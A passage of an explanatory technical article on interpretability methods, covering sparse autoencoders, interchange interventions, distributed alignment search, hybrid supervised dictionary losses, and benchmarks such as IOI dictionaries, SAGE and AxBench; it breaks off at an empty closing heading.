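# Adding counterfactual or concept-label supervision to sparse dictionary training

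## Sparse dictionaries, interchange interventions and how they can be combined

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one to split them into parts that a person can read. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains what trained networks do by studying the computation inside them. An SAE learns its parts without labels, so researchers don't know beforehand what the parts will represent. Supervised methods in the same field start with a chosen concept, such as the country a city lies in, and use labelled examples to find where the network represents it. These methods are better at finding the chosen concept, but they find nothing else. Several groups have therefore tried to combine the two approaches by adding a term to the usual SAE loss that ties some of the SAE's parts to known concepts.

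### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passing each one through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. The activation passed between layers has 512 coordinates in Pythia-70M, a small model often used in interpretability work, and 4,096 in Llama2-7B. Image networks also compute activations, but at positions in the image instead of at tokens.

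Reading an activation coordinate by coordinate mostly fails, because a single coordinate often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition: a network can store more features than it has coordinates if it gives each feature its own direction and only a few features are active at once. On that hypothesis every activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, and the task is to recover the set, which goes by the name of a dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this with an autoencoder that has one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a code $c$, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

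$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c = \sum_i c_i f_i$$

Each row of the matrix $M$ is one dictionary direction $f_i$. The matching coordinate $c_i$, a latent, gives the amount of that direction in the activation, and the ReLU function sets negative amounts to zero. The code is longer than the activation: Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, for example, trained 16,384 latents on the 4,096 coordinates of Llama2-7B. Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for encoding and decoding, while many other SAEs learn two separate ones. Training minimises

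$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert c \rVert_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to the sum of the latents' sizes, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that sets its strength. It pushes most latents to zero. The rows of $M$ have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty without becoming sparser, by shrinking every latent and lengthening the rows to compensate.

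This loss depends only on the activation, its reconstruction and the code, not on labels or the network's answer. A latent can therefore represent a concept at whatever level of detail helps lower the loss. Cunningham and colleagues describe a latent in Pythia that fires on some apostrophes and nothing else, while other latents fire on the apostrophes in words like "they'll" and "don't". An investigator who wanted one "apostrophe" variable would have to combine several latents. The squared error also weights a direction by how much of the activation's length it accounts for, regardless of its effect on later layers. Omitting a short component that determines the network's answer therefore raises the error less than omitting a long one that no later layer uses.

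Dictionary training may still produce useful latents without aiming for them. Cunningham and colleagues note that their training "does not emphasize any particular task", yet it helped with indirect object identification, in which the model completes sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with the right name. They replaced selected latents with the values from a sentence about a different person and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for that other sentence. To get equally close, they needed fewer replacements with SAE latents than with principal components, the standard unsupervised alternative. Raising $\alpha$ made the dictionaries sparser, but they reconstructed less well, and even with many latents replaced the predictions stayed further from the target.

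### Causal variables and interchange interventions

The claim that a network "represents" a city's country is causal, and testing it requires a simple causal model of the task. For questions about cities, this model might have one variable each for country, continent and language. The city's name fixes all three, and the question determines which of them the answer depends on. The claim is then that some part of the network's activation has the same causal role as the country variable.

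An interchange intervention uses two inputs to test whether part of a network's activation holds a given variable. The investigator runs the network on a source input and saves the part thought to hold the variable. They then run the network on a base input, overwrite the same part of its activation with the saved values, and let the remaining layers finish the computation. Since the saved values come from a real input, they are at least values the network can produce in that part of the activation.

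Suppose the base is Paris and the source is Tokyo, following Huang and colleagues, whose benchmark of entities and their attributes is based on swaps of this kind. The source prompt can be as simple as "Tokyo is a large city". The swap happens at the last token of the city's name.

| Base prompt | Normal answer | Correct answer after swapping only "country" | Likely answer after swapping the whole activation |
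|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan | Japan |
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| People in Paris speak | French | French | Japanese |

The top row alone would prove little, because copying everything about Tokyo also produces "Japan". We need the other two rows to show that the swapped part carries only the country. Huang and colleagues therefore compute two scores. Cause is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value, and Iso is the share that leave the other attributes unchanged. The Disentangle score is the average of the two.

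The expected answer "Europe" in the middle row assumes that the network stores country and continent separately. Huang and colleagues point out that being in Japan entails being in Asia, so a network that worked out the continent from the country would be right to answer "Asia" after the swap. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) adopts the same convention: when Toronto receives Tokyo's country, the country prompt should yield Japan and the answer to the continent prompt should not change. A low score can mean either that the method selected the wrong part of the network's representation or that the network never separated the two attributes. Huang and colleagues found pairs, country with language and latitude with longitude, that none of their five supervised methods could separate, and they interpret this as information about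 how the model organises its knowledge.

Interchange intervention accuracy condenses such tests into one number. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the causal model, $\mathcal{N}$ for the network, $X$ for a variable and $\Pi_X$ for the part of the activation aligned with it. Over a set $D$ of base and source pairs $(b, s)$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b) = \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(s)}(b)\,\right]$$

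Here $X(s)$ is the value of the variable on the source input. The bracket equals 1 when the causal model and the network, each after its own swap, give the same answer. Researchers usually discard inputs that the network gets wrong without any intervention, so that the score measures localization rather than the network's accuracy on the task.

### Distributed alignment search

The discussion so far assumes we know which part of the activation to swap. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a network with two hidden units to show why finding that part is hard. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its hidden units hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the sum of the hidden units exceeds 1.8, which is correct for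 all four input pairs.

Suppose the base input is (0, 1), the source is (1, 1), and the investigator assumes that the first hidden unit holds the first input. The intervention sets that unit to its source value, 0.60, and leaves the second unit at its base value, 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The causal model outputs "true" when its first variable is set to true, so the test fails. The first input is spread over both hidden units. If the investigator first rotates the hidden vector back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly the first input. Swapping that coordinate and rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88 and the output "true".

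Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation by gradient descent. For one variable, let $Q$ be a matrix whose $k$ columns are perpendicular directions of length one in activation space. The swap replaces only the portion of the base activation $x_b$ that lies along those directions:

$$x' = x_b + QQ^{\top}(x_s - x_b)$$

The network continues from $x'$, and the loss compares its output with the answer $y^{*}$ that the causal model gives after the corresponding swap:

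$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}} = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathcal{N}_{x \leftarrow x'}(b),\; y^{*}\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a category. The network's weights stay frozen and only $Q$ changes. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. They reached an accuracy of 1.00 on the training pairs at the best setting, compared with 0.60 for a brute-force search over groups of neurons.

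This loss does not penalize changes to the other attributes. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a multi-task version that adds the Iso requirement to training, so the network's answer for every other attribute must still match the base after the swap. This version raised the Disentangle score by 3.6 percentage points on cities and other entities absent from training and by 8.3 points on unfamiliar prompts.

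Two results in the DAS paper bear on any method that optimises for swaps. First, Geiger and colleagues ran the search on untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise the accuracy in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. A supervised search with enough directions to choose from can therefore partly create the structure it reports. Second, in a BERT language model that judges whether one sentence entails another, DAS found a subspace for the entailment relation between two words with perfect accuracy. A further search then split that subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so it stored the words rather than the relation between them. A high score therefore supports the investigator's label for a subspace but does not rule out a finer description.

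### The hybrid objective

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, write the SAE loss and the DAS loss in one notation, as two ways of learning a translation from activations into features. The SAE gets its features from the activations alone; DAS gets them from a causal model. Once the two stand side by side it is a short step to add them up:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hybrid}} = \underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \underbrace{\alpha \lVert c \rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity}} + \underbrace{\beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{sup}}}_{\text{supervision}}$$

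Usually, the investigator reserves a set $S$ of supervised latents for named concepts and leaves the rest free of supervision. When $\beta$ is zero, this is an ordinary SAE. When $\beta$ is very large, the supervised latents fit their labels or counterfactuals, and the free latents reconstruct what remains. At intermediate values, the reconstruction and supervised terms can conflict. For example, if a "country" latent also encodes things that tend to accompany the country, such as its language, reconstruction error falls but a supervised term that penalizes poor isolation rises.

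The supervised term comes in three forms. A swap loss puts the interchange intervention inside dictionary training. It exchanges the supervised latents between base and source and compares the network's answer with the causal model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{swap}} = \mathrm{CE}\Big(\mathcal{N}_{x \leftarrow x'}(b),\; y^{*}\Big), \qquad x' = x_b + \sum_{j \in S}\big(c_j(x_s) - c_j(x_b)\big) f_j$$

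This is the DAS loss with dictionary directions in place of the columns of $Q$. The swap above adds only the difference between the two codes to the original activation, as Cunningham and colleagues did in their experiment. This preserves whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which would be lost if we swapped inside the code and decoded the result. A swap loss adds computation because each training step must run the later layers of the network and backpropagate through them. The loss also needs a causal model to supply the counterfactual answers.

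Supervision with concept labels takes less computation than supervision with counterfactuals. If $y_j$ is 1 when concept $j$ is present in the input and 0 otherwise, the supervised term can be a plain classification loss on each reserved latent, and the network need not run beyond the layer on which the dictionary is trained. However, this term establishes only a correlation between latent and label. Probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a concept from an activation, have the same weakness. Geiger and colleagues stress that a probe may succeed by using information that plays no causal role in the network's behaviour.

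A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each unit represents one named concept, and all later computation must go through it. A strict bottleneck discards any information that the named concepts don't cover. Adding sparse latents can keep that information, but it also lets later computation bypass the named units. Both this design and reserved latents can suffer from concept leakage, where information about a labelled concept persists in other latents, and from feature absorption, where specific latents take over cases that a general one should cover.

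All three forms act while the dictionary is still learning. A good deal of work with SAEs uses supervision later, merely to choose among finished latents, and the difference is easy to miss because the data can be identical. Huang and colleagues trained their SAE without labels, then fitted a linear classifier that predicts each attribute from the latents and kept the latents with large weights. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, took publicly available SAEs and learned a mask over their latents. If $z_b$ and $z_s$ are the codes for base and source, the masked swap is

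$$z' = \big(1 - \sigma(m/T)\big) \circ z_b + \sigma(m/T) \circ z_s$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each entry of $m$ into the range from 0 to 1, $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry, and the temperature $T$ falls during training until every latent is either swapped or left alone. The mask learns from the same interchange interventions as DAS. It cannot move a direction, though. If the finished dictionary has a latent that mixes country with continent, the mask must take the mixture or leave it.

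Mueller and colleagues applied the same masking procedure to SAE latents, raw neurons and principal components, so all three received the same supervision from the causal model. SAE latents still performed no better than neurons, and DAS performed best overall. The SAE's directions are probably the main cause, although its reconstruction error may also contribute. A hybrid objective addresses the directions, since its supervised term can change them during training.

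### Earlier supervised dictionaries and interchange intervention training

Researchers in signal processing combined sparse dictionaries with label supervision well before anyone trained SAEs on language models. *Supervised Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and colleagues, 2008) noted that sparse models were good at restoring images and aimed to make them discriminative as well. It used one dictionary shared by all classes and a decision function for each class, and tested the method on handwritten digits and textures. *Discriminative K-SVD for Dictionary Learning in Face Recognition* (Zhang and Li, 2010) extended K-SVD, a standard algorithm for learning dictionaries, to fit a linear classifier at the same time. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) gave a general formulation that also covered partly labelled data, regression and compressed sensing, which is the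 recovery of a signal from few measurements. The closest ancestor of a reserved latent is label-consistent K-SVD, introduced in *Learning a Discriminative Dictionary for Sparse Coding via Label Consistent K-SVD* (Jiang, Lin and Davis, 2011). *Label Consistent K-SVD*, by the same three researchers, describes the algorithm as tying a label to each dictionary item and minimising the sum of a reconstruction error, a classification error and a "discriminative sparse-code error", which pushes signals of one class towards the items with its label. Most of this work aimed to classify images of faces, digits, textures or objects, and none of it examined whether a direction had any effect inside another system.

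The swap loss has a separate origin in interchange intervention training, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, published a year before DAS. The loss has the same shape as that of DAS, but there the alignment is fixed in advance and the network's own weights $\theta$ change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta) = \sum_{(b,s)} \mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathcal{H}_{X \leftarrow X(s)}(b),\; \mathcal{N}^{\theta}_{\Pi_X \leftarrow \Pi_X(s)}(b)\big)$$

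Because the swapped values come from the source run, the gradient flows back through both runs and updates the lower layers twice. If the loss reaches zero, the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network.

One of their experiments compares swaps with labels directly. Each input shows four handwritten digits in a grid, the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer, and the test images put digits in positions where they never appeared in training. Ordinary training gave an interchange intervention accuracy of 20.60% on the test images. Training the network to predict each digit's label from the matching quadrant of its activation left the accuracy at 20.50%, while swap training raised it to 94.85% and the two together reached 96.64%. Labels did better on a navigation task with new combinations of colour and shape, where they raised the score from 44.26% to 68.42%,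 close to the 70.63% of swap training. Both kinds of supervision change the network under study, so the accuracy measures structure that the training put there. A hybrid dictionary on a frozen network has a harder task, because it must find directions for a variable that the network may or may not have formed by itself.

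## Supervised feature dictionaries for indirect object identification and other known concepts

A dictionary whose directions are all fixed by labels is a useful baseline for judging what a hybrid objective adds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, computed such a dictionary for one narrow task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and measured SAEs against it.

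### The task and its three attributes

The task is indirect object identification (IOI), on which Cunningham and colleagues had also tried out their dictionaries. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Three attributes describe any prompt of this kind:

- **IO**, the indirect object, is the name that occurs once (Mary).
- **S**, the subject, is the name that occurs twice (John).
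- **Pos** is the order of the two names in the opening clause. Its value is ABB if the indirect object comes first, as it does here, and BAB if the subject does.

The choice of attributes is based on earlier work, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2023), which traced the task to 26 of GPT-2 Small's attention heads, the components that move information between token positions. According to that paper, some heads detect which name is repeated and where it appears. Others carry that signal to the last token, where "name mover" heads avoid the repeated name and copy the other one to the output. On this account, the network uses all three attributes. Makelov and colleagues found no other set of attributes that did better in their tests, and a more expressive set ended up approximating the same vectors.

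GPT-2 Small gets about 91% of these prompts right. Accuracy is a coarse measure of a small intervention's effect, so Makelov and colleagues mostly report the logit difference, which is the log-probability of the IO name minus that of the S name. It averages about 3.3 without intervention.

### Computing the dictionary from labels

The calculation starts at one location in the model, such as the output of one attention head at the last token. Makelov and colleagues recorded the activation $x(p)$ there for 20,000 prompts $p$ and subtracted the average activation $\bar{x}$. They then assumed that the rest is a sum of three vectors, one for each attribute:

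$$x(p) \approx \bar{x} + u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{IO}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{S}=\mathrm{S}(p)} + u_{\mathrm{Pos}=\mathrm{Pos}(p)}$$

For the prompt above, the three vectors are those for "IO is Mary", "S is John" and "Pos is ABB". The dictionary holds one vector for every name as IO, one for every name as S, and two for Pos. Each vector used has a coefficient of exactly 1. An SAE is more flexible because its latents can take any positive value, but on-off vectors suit this task because a name is either in a sentence or not.

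The best vectors are those with the smallest squared reconstruction error, and ordinary least squares finds them. Let $A$ be a matrix with one centred activation per row. Let $C$ have one row per prompt and one column per attribute value, with a 1 where the prompt has that value and a 0 elsewhere, so that every row contains three ones. The vectors are the rows of the matrix $U$ that solves

$$\min_{U}\; \frac{1}{N}\lVert A - CU \rVert_F^2, \qquad U^{*} = (C^{\top}C)^{+}C^{\top}A$$

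where $N$ is the number of prompts and the plus sign stands for the pseudo-inverse. An ordinary inverse does not exist here, because the columns for each attribute all add up to the same column of ones. The objective is the reconstruction term of the SAE loss. The sparsity term has dropped out, since the labels already limit every activation to three active vectors.

A simpler recipe gave the main results. To get the vector for "IO is Mary", average the activations of all prompts in which Mary is the indirect object, and subtract the overall average:

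$$u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\big[x(p) \mid \mathrm{IO}(p)=\mathrm{Mary}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[x(p)\big]$$

This works if the attributes vary independently in the data, as they do in the IOI prompts. Suppose two subject names are equally common overall, but John is the subject in 80% of the prompts with Mary. The average over Mary's prompts then contains Mary's own vector plus 0.6 times John's (0.8 minus 0.2, because the other subject's vector is the negative of John's). Least squares avoids this mixture because it fits all the vectors together, and Makelov and colleagues recommend it for the general case.

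If no linear classifier can detect an attribute in the activations, its average vectors shrink towards zero as the data grow, so including an irrelevant attribute does little harm. Redundant attributes do more harm, because each one's averages contain all the shared information and adding them counts it twice.

An earlier causal analysis had already picked out the attributes and the heads. Otherwise, the vectors might describe the activation without controlling anything, since, unlike DAS, neither recipe uses the network's outputs.

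### Editing one name

Changing the indirect object from Mary to Mike takes one subtraction and one addition:

$$x_{\mathrm{edited}} = x - u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mary}} + u_{\mathrm{IO}=\mathrm{Mike}}$$

The rest of the activation stays the same. If the two vectors isolate the name, the network should behave as if its input had been "When Mike and John went to the store". An interchange intervention tests this by substituting the real activations from that sentence. Edit accuracy is the share of prompts on which the vector arithmetic and the real activations lead to the same next token.

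Makelov and colleagues edited whole groups of attention heads that share a role, because GPT-2 Small has backup heads that can mask a change to a single head. They computed all the edited activations beforehand and inserted them together. When heads were edited one after another, activations in later layers already reflected the earlier edits, and editing them again pushed the network into states it does not normally reach.

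The expected effect of an edit depends on where it is made. Changing the IO name at the output of the name movers should directly change the predicted name. In the heads that carry the signal about the repeated name, changing S or Pos should lower the logit difference, while changing IO should have no effect.

### Three tests of a dictionary

Makelov and colleagues test approximation, control and interpretability, and they apply the same three tests to supervised dictionaries and SAEs.

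The approximation test measures sufficiency and necessity. The sufficiency test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures how much of the logit difference survives. The necessity test deletes the reconstruction and leaves only the average activation plus the reconstruction error. If the error contains nothing needed for the task, the network should do as badly as it does with the average alone. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests with only three active vectors per activation.

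In the editing test, **control**, the supervised vectors agreed with the real counterfactual activations on more than 80% of prompts for every attribute and group of heads. The figures for S deserve less weight because changing the subject often leaves the predicted word unchanged, so making no edit also scores highly.

**Interpretability** asks whether a latent fires on the inputs that its description names. Precision is the share of the latent's active prompts that fit the description, and recall is the share of fitting prompts on which the latent is active. The $F_1$ score combines them:

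$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{precision} \cdot \mathrm{recall}}{\mathrm{precision} + \mathrm{recall}}$$

An $F_1$ of 0.8 means that precision and recall are both at least 0.67. Supervised vectors score a perfect 1 by construction, so the test is uninformative for them. Makelov and colleagues therefore looked at how the vectors interact inside the network. An attention head computes where to attend by multiplying a query vector with a key vector, and writing both as sums of dictionary vectors splits the product into pairwise terms. Most of these terms were close to zero, and the few large ones were those predicted by Wang and colleagues' account.

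### How the sparse autoencoders compared

The SAEs came in two kinds. Task SAEs learned from activations on IOI prompts only, while full-distribution SAEs learned from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. Neither kind has a latent reserved for "Mary", so the control test needs a rule for choosing latents to edit. Take the original activation $x_s$ and the real counterfactual activation $x_t$. The rule looks for at most $k$ latents to remove from the original or add from the counterfactual, so that the result comes as close as possible to $x_t$:

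$$\min_{|R \cup A| \le k}\; \Big\lVert x_s - \sum_{i\in R}\alpha_i f_i + \sum_{i\in A}\beta_i f_i - x_t \Big\rVert_2$$

Here $f_i$ are the dictionary directions, $R$ and $A$ are the sets of removed and added latents, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are their sizes in the two activations. A greedy search gives an approximate solution. The rule makes the test easier for SAEs, since it can choose different latents for every prompt and has access to the target activation. To detect edits that overwrite everything, Makelov and colleagues also measured the share of the reconstruction that each edit removed.

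In the 2024 experiments, the task SAEs approximated the activations clearly less well than the supervised dictionary, though not disastrously. Changing two, four or six of their latents could edit Pos and, to a small extent, IO. Their most successful edits removed a larger share of the activation than the supervised edits. Full-distribution SAEs did worse on all of these measures. They often needed 32 or more changed latents for a detectable effect, and some of those edits removed nearly the whole reconstruction.

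As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained task SAEs whose directions stayed frozen at their random starting values. These performed far worse than ordinary task SAEs, which shows that training the directions makes them more useful for editing. But they performed about as well as the full-distribution SAEs, so for changing a name in an IOI prompt, directions learned from general web text had no advantage over random directions with an encoder fitted to the task.

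The same SAEs looked much better on interpretability. Makelov and colleagues matched latents against single names, names in a given position, groups of names and similar descriptions, and found many good matches in both kinds of SAE. In the task SAEs, keeping only the latents with an $F_1$ of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the network's performance, and removing them caused much of the performance loss that results from replacing the activations with their mean. A latent with a clear description is therefore not necessarily useful for changing the attribute it describes.

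### Feature occlusion and over-splitting

Two patterns in the task SAEs are directly relevant to hybrid training because both involve variables that a dictionary trained without labels handles badly, even when the data contain little else.

Feature occlusion occurs when an activation carries two attributes and the SAE learns latents mainly for the one with the longer vectors. Makelov and colleagues found it in the queries of one name mover head, which contain both the IO and the S name. Removing either name changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet the SAEs learned latents for many individual IO names and few for S names, across a wide range of dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties.

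The supervised vectors for IO names were slightly longer than those for S names at this location. To test whether this difference hid the S names from SAEs, Makelov and colleagues subtracted a fraction of the supervised IO vector from every activation and trained new SAEs on the result. The larger the fraction, the more S names the SAEs found. A toy model with random vectors of the same lengths behaved similarly. The squared error in the SAE loss gives more weight to longer vectors, as the previous section explained, and here a small difference in length was enough to hide a variable that the network uses. A classification loss on a reserved latent depends on how well the concept can be read from the activation, so labels ought to help when occlusion occurs.

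Over-splitting is the opposite fault, where an SAE uses too many latents for one attribute. Pos has two values, so two latents would be enough, but in the same head the SAEs split it into ten or more. Each latent fired on a small set of prompts that shared a Pos value but had nothing else recognisable in common, and the sets hardly overlapped. In feature absorption, by contrast, the specific latents have a meaning of their own.

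SAEs trained with other random seeds or datasets found Pos latents that resembled each other more than chance would predict, which is evidence against overfitting. Makelov and colleagues then built a toy dataset from two round clouds of points, for which an ideal SAE would have one latent per cloud. They showed that an SAE with many suitably randomised latents reaches a lower loss than this ideal one, at any strength of the sparsity penalty and even with unlimited data. Presumably the extra latents reconstruct some of the random scatter within each cloud. If the same holds in real networks, more data will not prevent over-splitting, because the loss rewards it. Makelov and colleagues add that the human description may be at fault, since the best sparse description of the activations need not include a single binary attribute that humans chose.

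### Better-tuned sparse autoencoders

The 2024 comparison used the ordinary SAE design, without an exhaustive search for good settings. In the conference version of the same work, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) added the newer gated and top-K designs, chose more carefully which trained SAEs to use for editing, and reached a more favourable conclusion. A gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how large it is. A top-K SAE keeps only the $K$ largest latents for each activation, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

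They made the editing test as strict for SAEs as for the supervised dictionary by allowing each edit to remove only one latent and add one. For the top-K SAEs, they set $K$ to 3, the number of active vectors in the supervised dictionary. Ordinary SAEs were still much worse than the supervised vectors, but gated SAEs and especially top-K SAEs were competitive with them. This result was strongest when a search could pick the best latents for each edit, and weaker when latents had to be chosen by their $F_1$ score for the name in question, as someone relying on the latents' descriptions would have to do.

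Swapping a single latent would prove little if the SAE had one latent for every combination of IO, S and Pos, because it could then pass the test without separating these attributes. Makelov and colleagues calculate that such an SAE would need about 100,000 latents, far more than any they trained. They again report how much of the activation each edit removed.

Given this result, the 2024 gap is no longer evidence that unlabelled training cannot find directions suitable for editing, because much of the gap came from one SAE design and its settings. If a hybrid objective is tested only against an ordinary SAE, its advantage may likewise come from a weak baseline.

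The successful SAEs still had advantages that a general-purpose SAE lacks. They were trained only on IOI prompts, in which the names and their order account for most of the variation, so the choice of training data partly substituted for labels. The value $K=3$ came from the supervised analysis, and the free search used the counterfactual activation itself. Ordinary SAEs trained on OpenWebText did even worse than ordinary task SAEs in the same test.

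### SAGE: the same method without a known circuit

The IOI comparison relied on a circuit that researchers had mapped by hand, and on a separate SAE for every location in it. Few tasks have a circuit mapped this way. *SAGE* (Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) automated the search for locations and reduced the number of SAEs.

To find the locations for one attribute, they took 250 pairs of prompts that differ only in that attribute. Ideally one would copy the activation from one prompt into the other at each connection between two heads and record the change in the logit difference, but that requires a separate run for each connection. Attribution patching estimates all the changes at once from gradients. If $e$ is the activation that passes along a connection and $L$ is the logit difference, the estimate is

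$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\mathrm{corr}} - e_{\mathrm{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\mathrm{clean}} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial e}\bigg|_{\mathrm{corr}}\right)$$

where "clean" and "corr" refer to the original and the altered prompt. Venhoff and colleagues kept the highest-scoring connections, 300 in the small models and 1,600 in the largest, and confirmed their importance by actually replacing the activations with averages.

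At these locations they computed supervised vectors as Makelov and colleagues had done, except that they gave each vector its own weight, fitted to each activation by least squares, because attributes in other tasks may vary in degree. They used published SAEs trained on the residual stream, the running sum to which every head adds its output. To describe a single head's output, they took the latents active in the residual stream, kept those whose directions aligned with the head's output at least as well as the average, and refitted their sizes.

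On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the supervised dictionary scored above 0.95 for both sufficiency and necessity, and more than 90% of its edits succeeded. Two published SAEs, with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, did much worse. Even changing 16 latents to edit the subject or the word order had little effect on the predictions. Venhoff and colleagues reached this result without using the known circuit, and it agrees with the earlier finding for full-distribution SAEs.

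The next experiment used an induction task, in which the model must continue a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. It covered Pythia-70M, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 for sufficiency and necessity in all three models, and more than 80% of edits succeeded. In Gemma-2-2B, changing two latents produced the right answer in about 25% of cases with an SAE of 65,000 latents, compared with about 5% for one of 16,000. Changing 16 latents raised the figure to between 40% and 50%.

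The low SAE scores need some caution because Venhoff and colleagues applied the SAEs to head outputs that the SAEs had not been trained on. Part of the shortfall may also come from the selection and refitting step. The supervised results are firmer and show that the method works beyond IOI. However, both tasks use short template sentences, and the investigator still has to name the attributes before the automated search can find where the network uses them.

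### AxBench: one direction for each of thousands of concepts

Names and word order are easy to label. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) extended supervised dictionaries to open-ended concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Its concept list comes from descriptions of SAE latents on the website Neuronpedia, written by language models (mostly GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini). The latents are from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. The main experiments use 500 concepts for each of four locations, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Wu and colleagues also released data and trained dictionaries for a list of 16,000 concepts.

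The labels are synthetic too. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive examples, which answer various instructions while incorporating the concept. The 72 negative examples are the Gemma model's own answers to instructions unrelated to the concept. The evaluation set also contains harder negatives, in which a word related to the concept appears in a different sense. Training one concept's direction on these 144 examples costs less than a cent.

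Wu and colleagues propose a method named ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation finetuning), which learns a single direction $w$ of length one for both detecting and producing a concept. For each token $i$ in a text, the size of the latent is

$$c_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i \cdot w)$$

During training, the method adds $w$ to the activation at every token, scaled by the average of the $k$ largest latents in the text:

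$$x_i' = x_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathrm{TopK}} c_j\Big)\, w$$

The loss then compares the altered network's predictions with a text $y$ that expresses the concept:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log P\big(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \mathrm{prompt};\; x \leftarrow x'\big) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin \mathrm{TopK}} |c_i|$$

The left-hand term is small if adding the direction makes the text more likely. The right-hand term pushes the latent towards zero on all but the $k$ strongest tokens. Like some hybrid objectives, the loss combines a supervised term, computed through the network's later layers, with a sparsity term. However, the sparsity is across tokens, and there is no reconstruction term. Each direction is also trained separately. The 16,000 directions form a dictionary only because they are collected together, and the loss does not require them to add up to the activation.

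AxBench tests detection and steering. The detection score, AUROC, is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher value than a text without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, Wu and colleagues add the direction while the model answers an instruction. A language model then gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. The table gives averages over the four locations.

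| Method | Use of the labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | Learn a direction for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Subtract the negative average from the positive one | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Learn a direction that classifies tokens | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent | None; Neuronpedia's description picks the latent | 0.695 | 0.165 |
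| SAE latent, reselected | Pick the latent that best separates the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | None; a language model writes an instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |

ReFT-r1 beat the SAE latents by a wide margin on both tests. Wu and colleagues report its average win rate in head-to-head steering comparisons as 81.8% in their results table but 88.0% in their text. It still did much worse than simply asking the model to mention the concept.

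For hybrid objectives, the results for the probe and the reselected latent are at least as informative. The probe detects concepts as well as ReFT-r1 does but is nearly useless for steering. Choosing SAE latents with labels instead of descriptions raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered steering performance. Both results support the earlier warning that, with label losses, a high classification score for a reserved latent is weak evidence that the latent can control the model. ReFT-r1 steers better because its loss depends on what the network does after the intervention.

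The comparison with SAEs also has a weakness that Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Neuronpedia's descriptions often concern single words and miss more abstract concepts, and a latent with a wrong description will fail a test based on that description even if its direction is good.

### The 2026 reply

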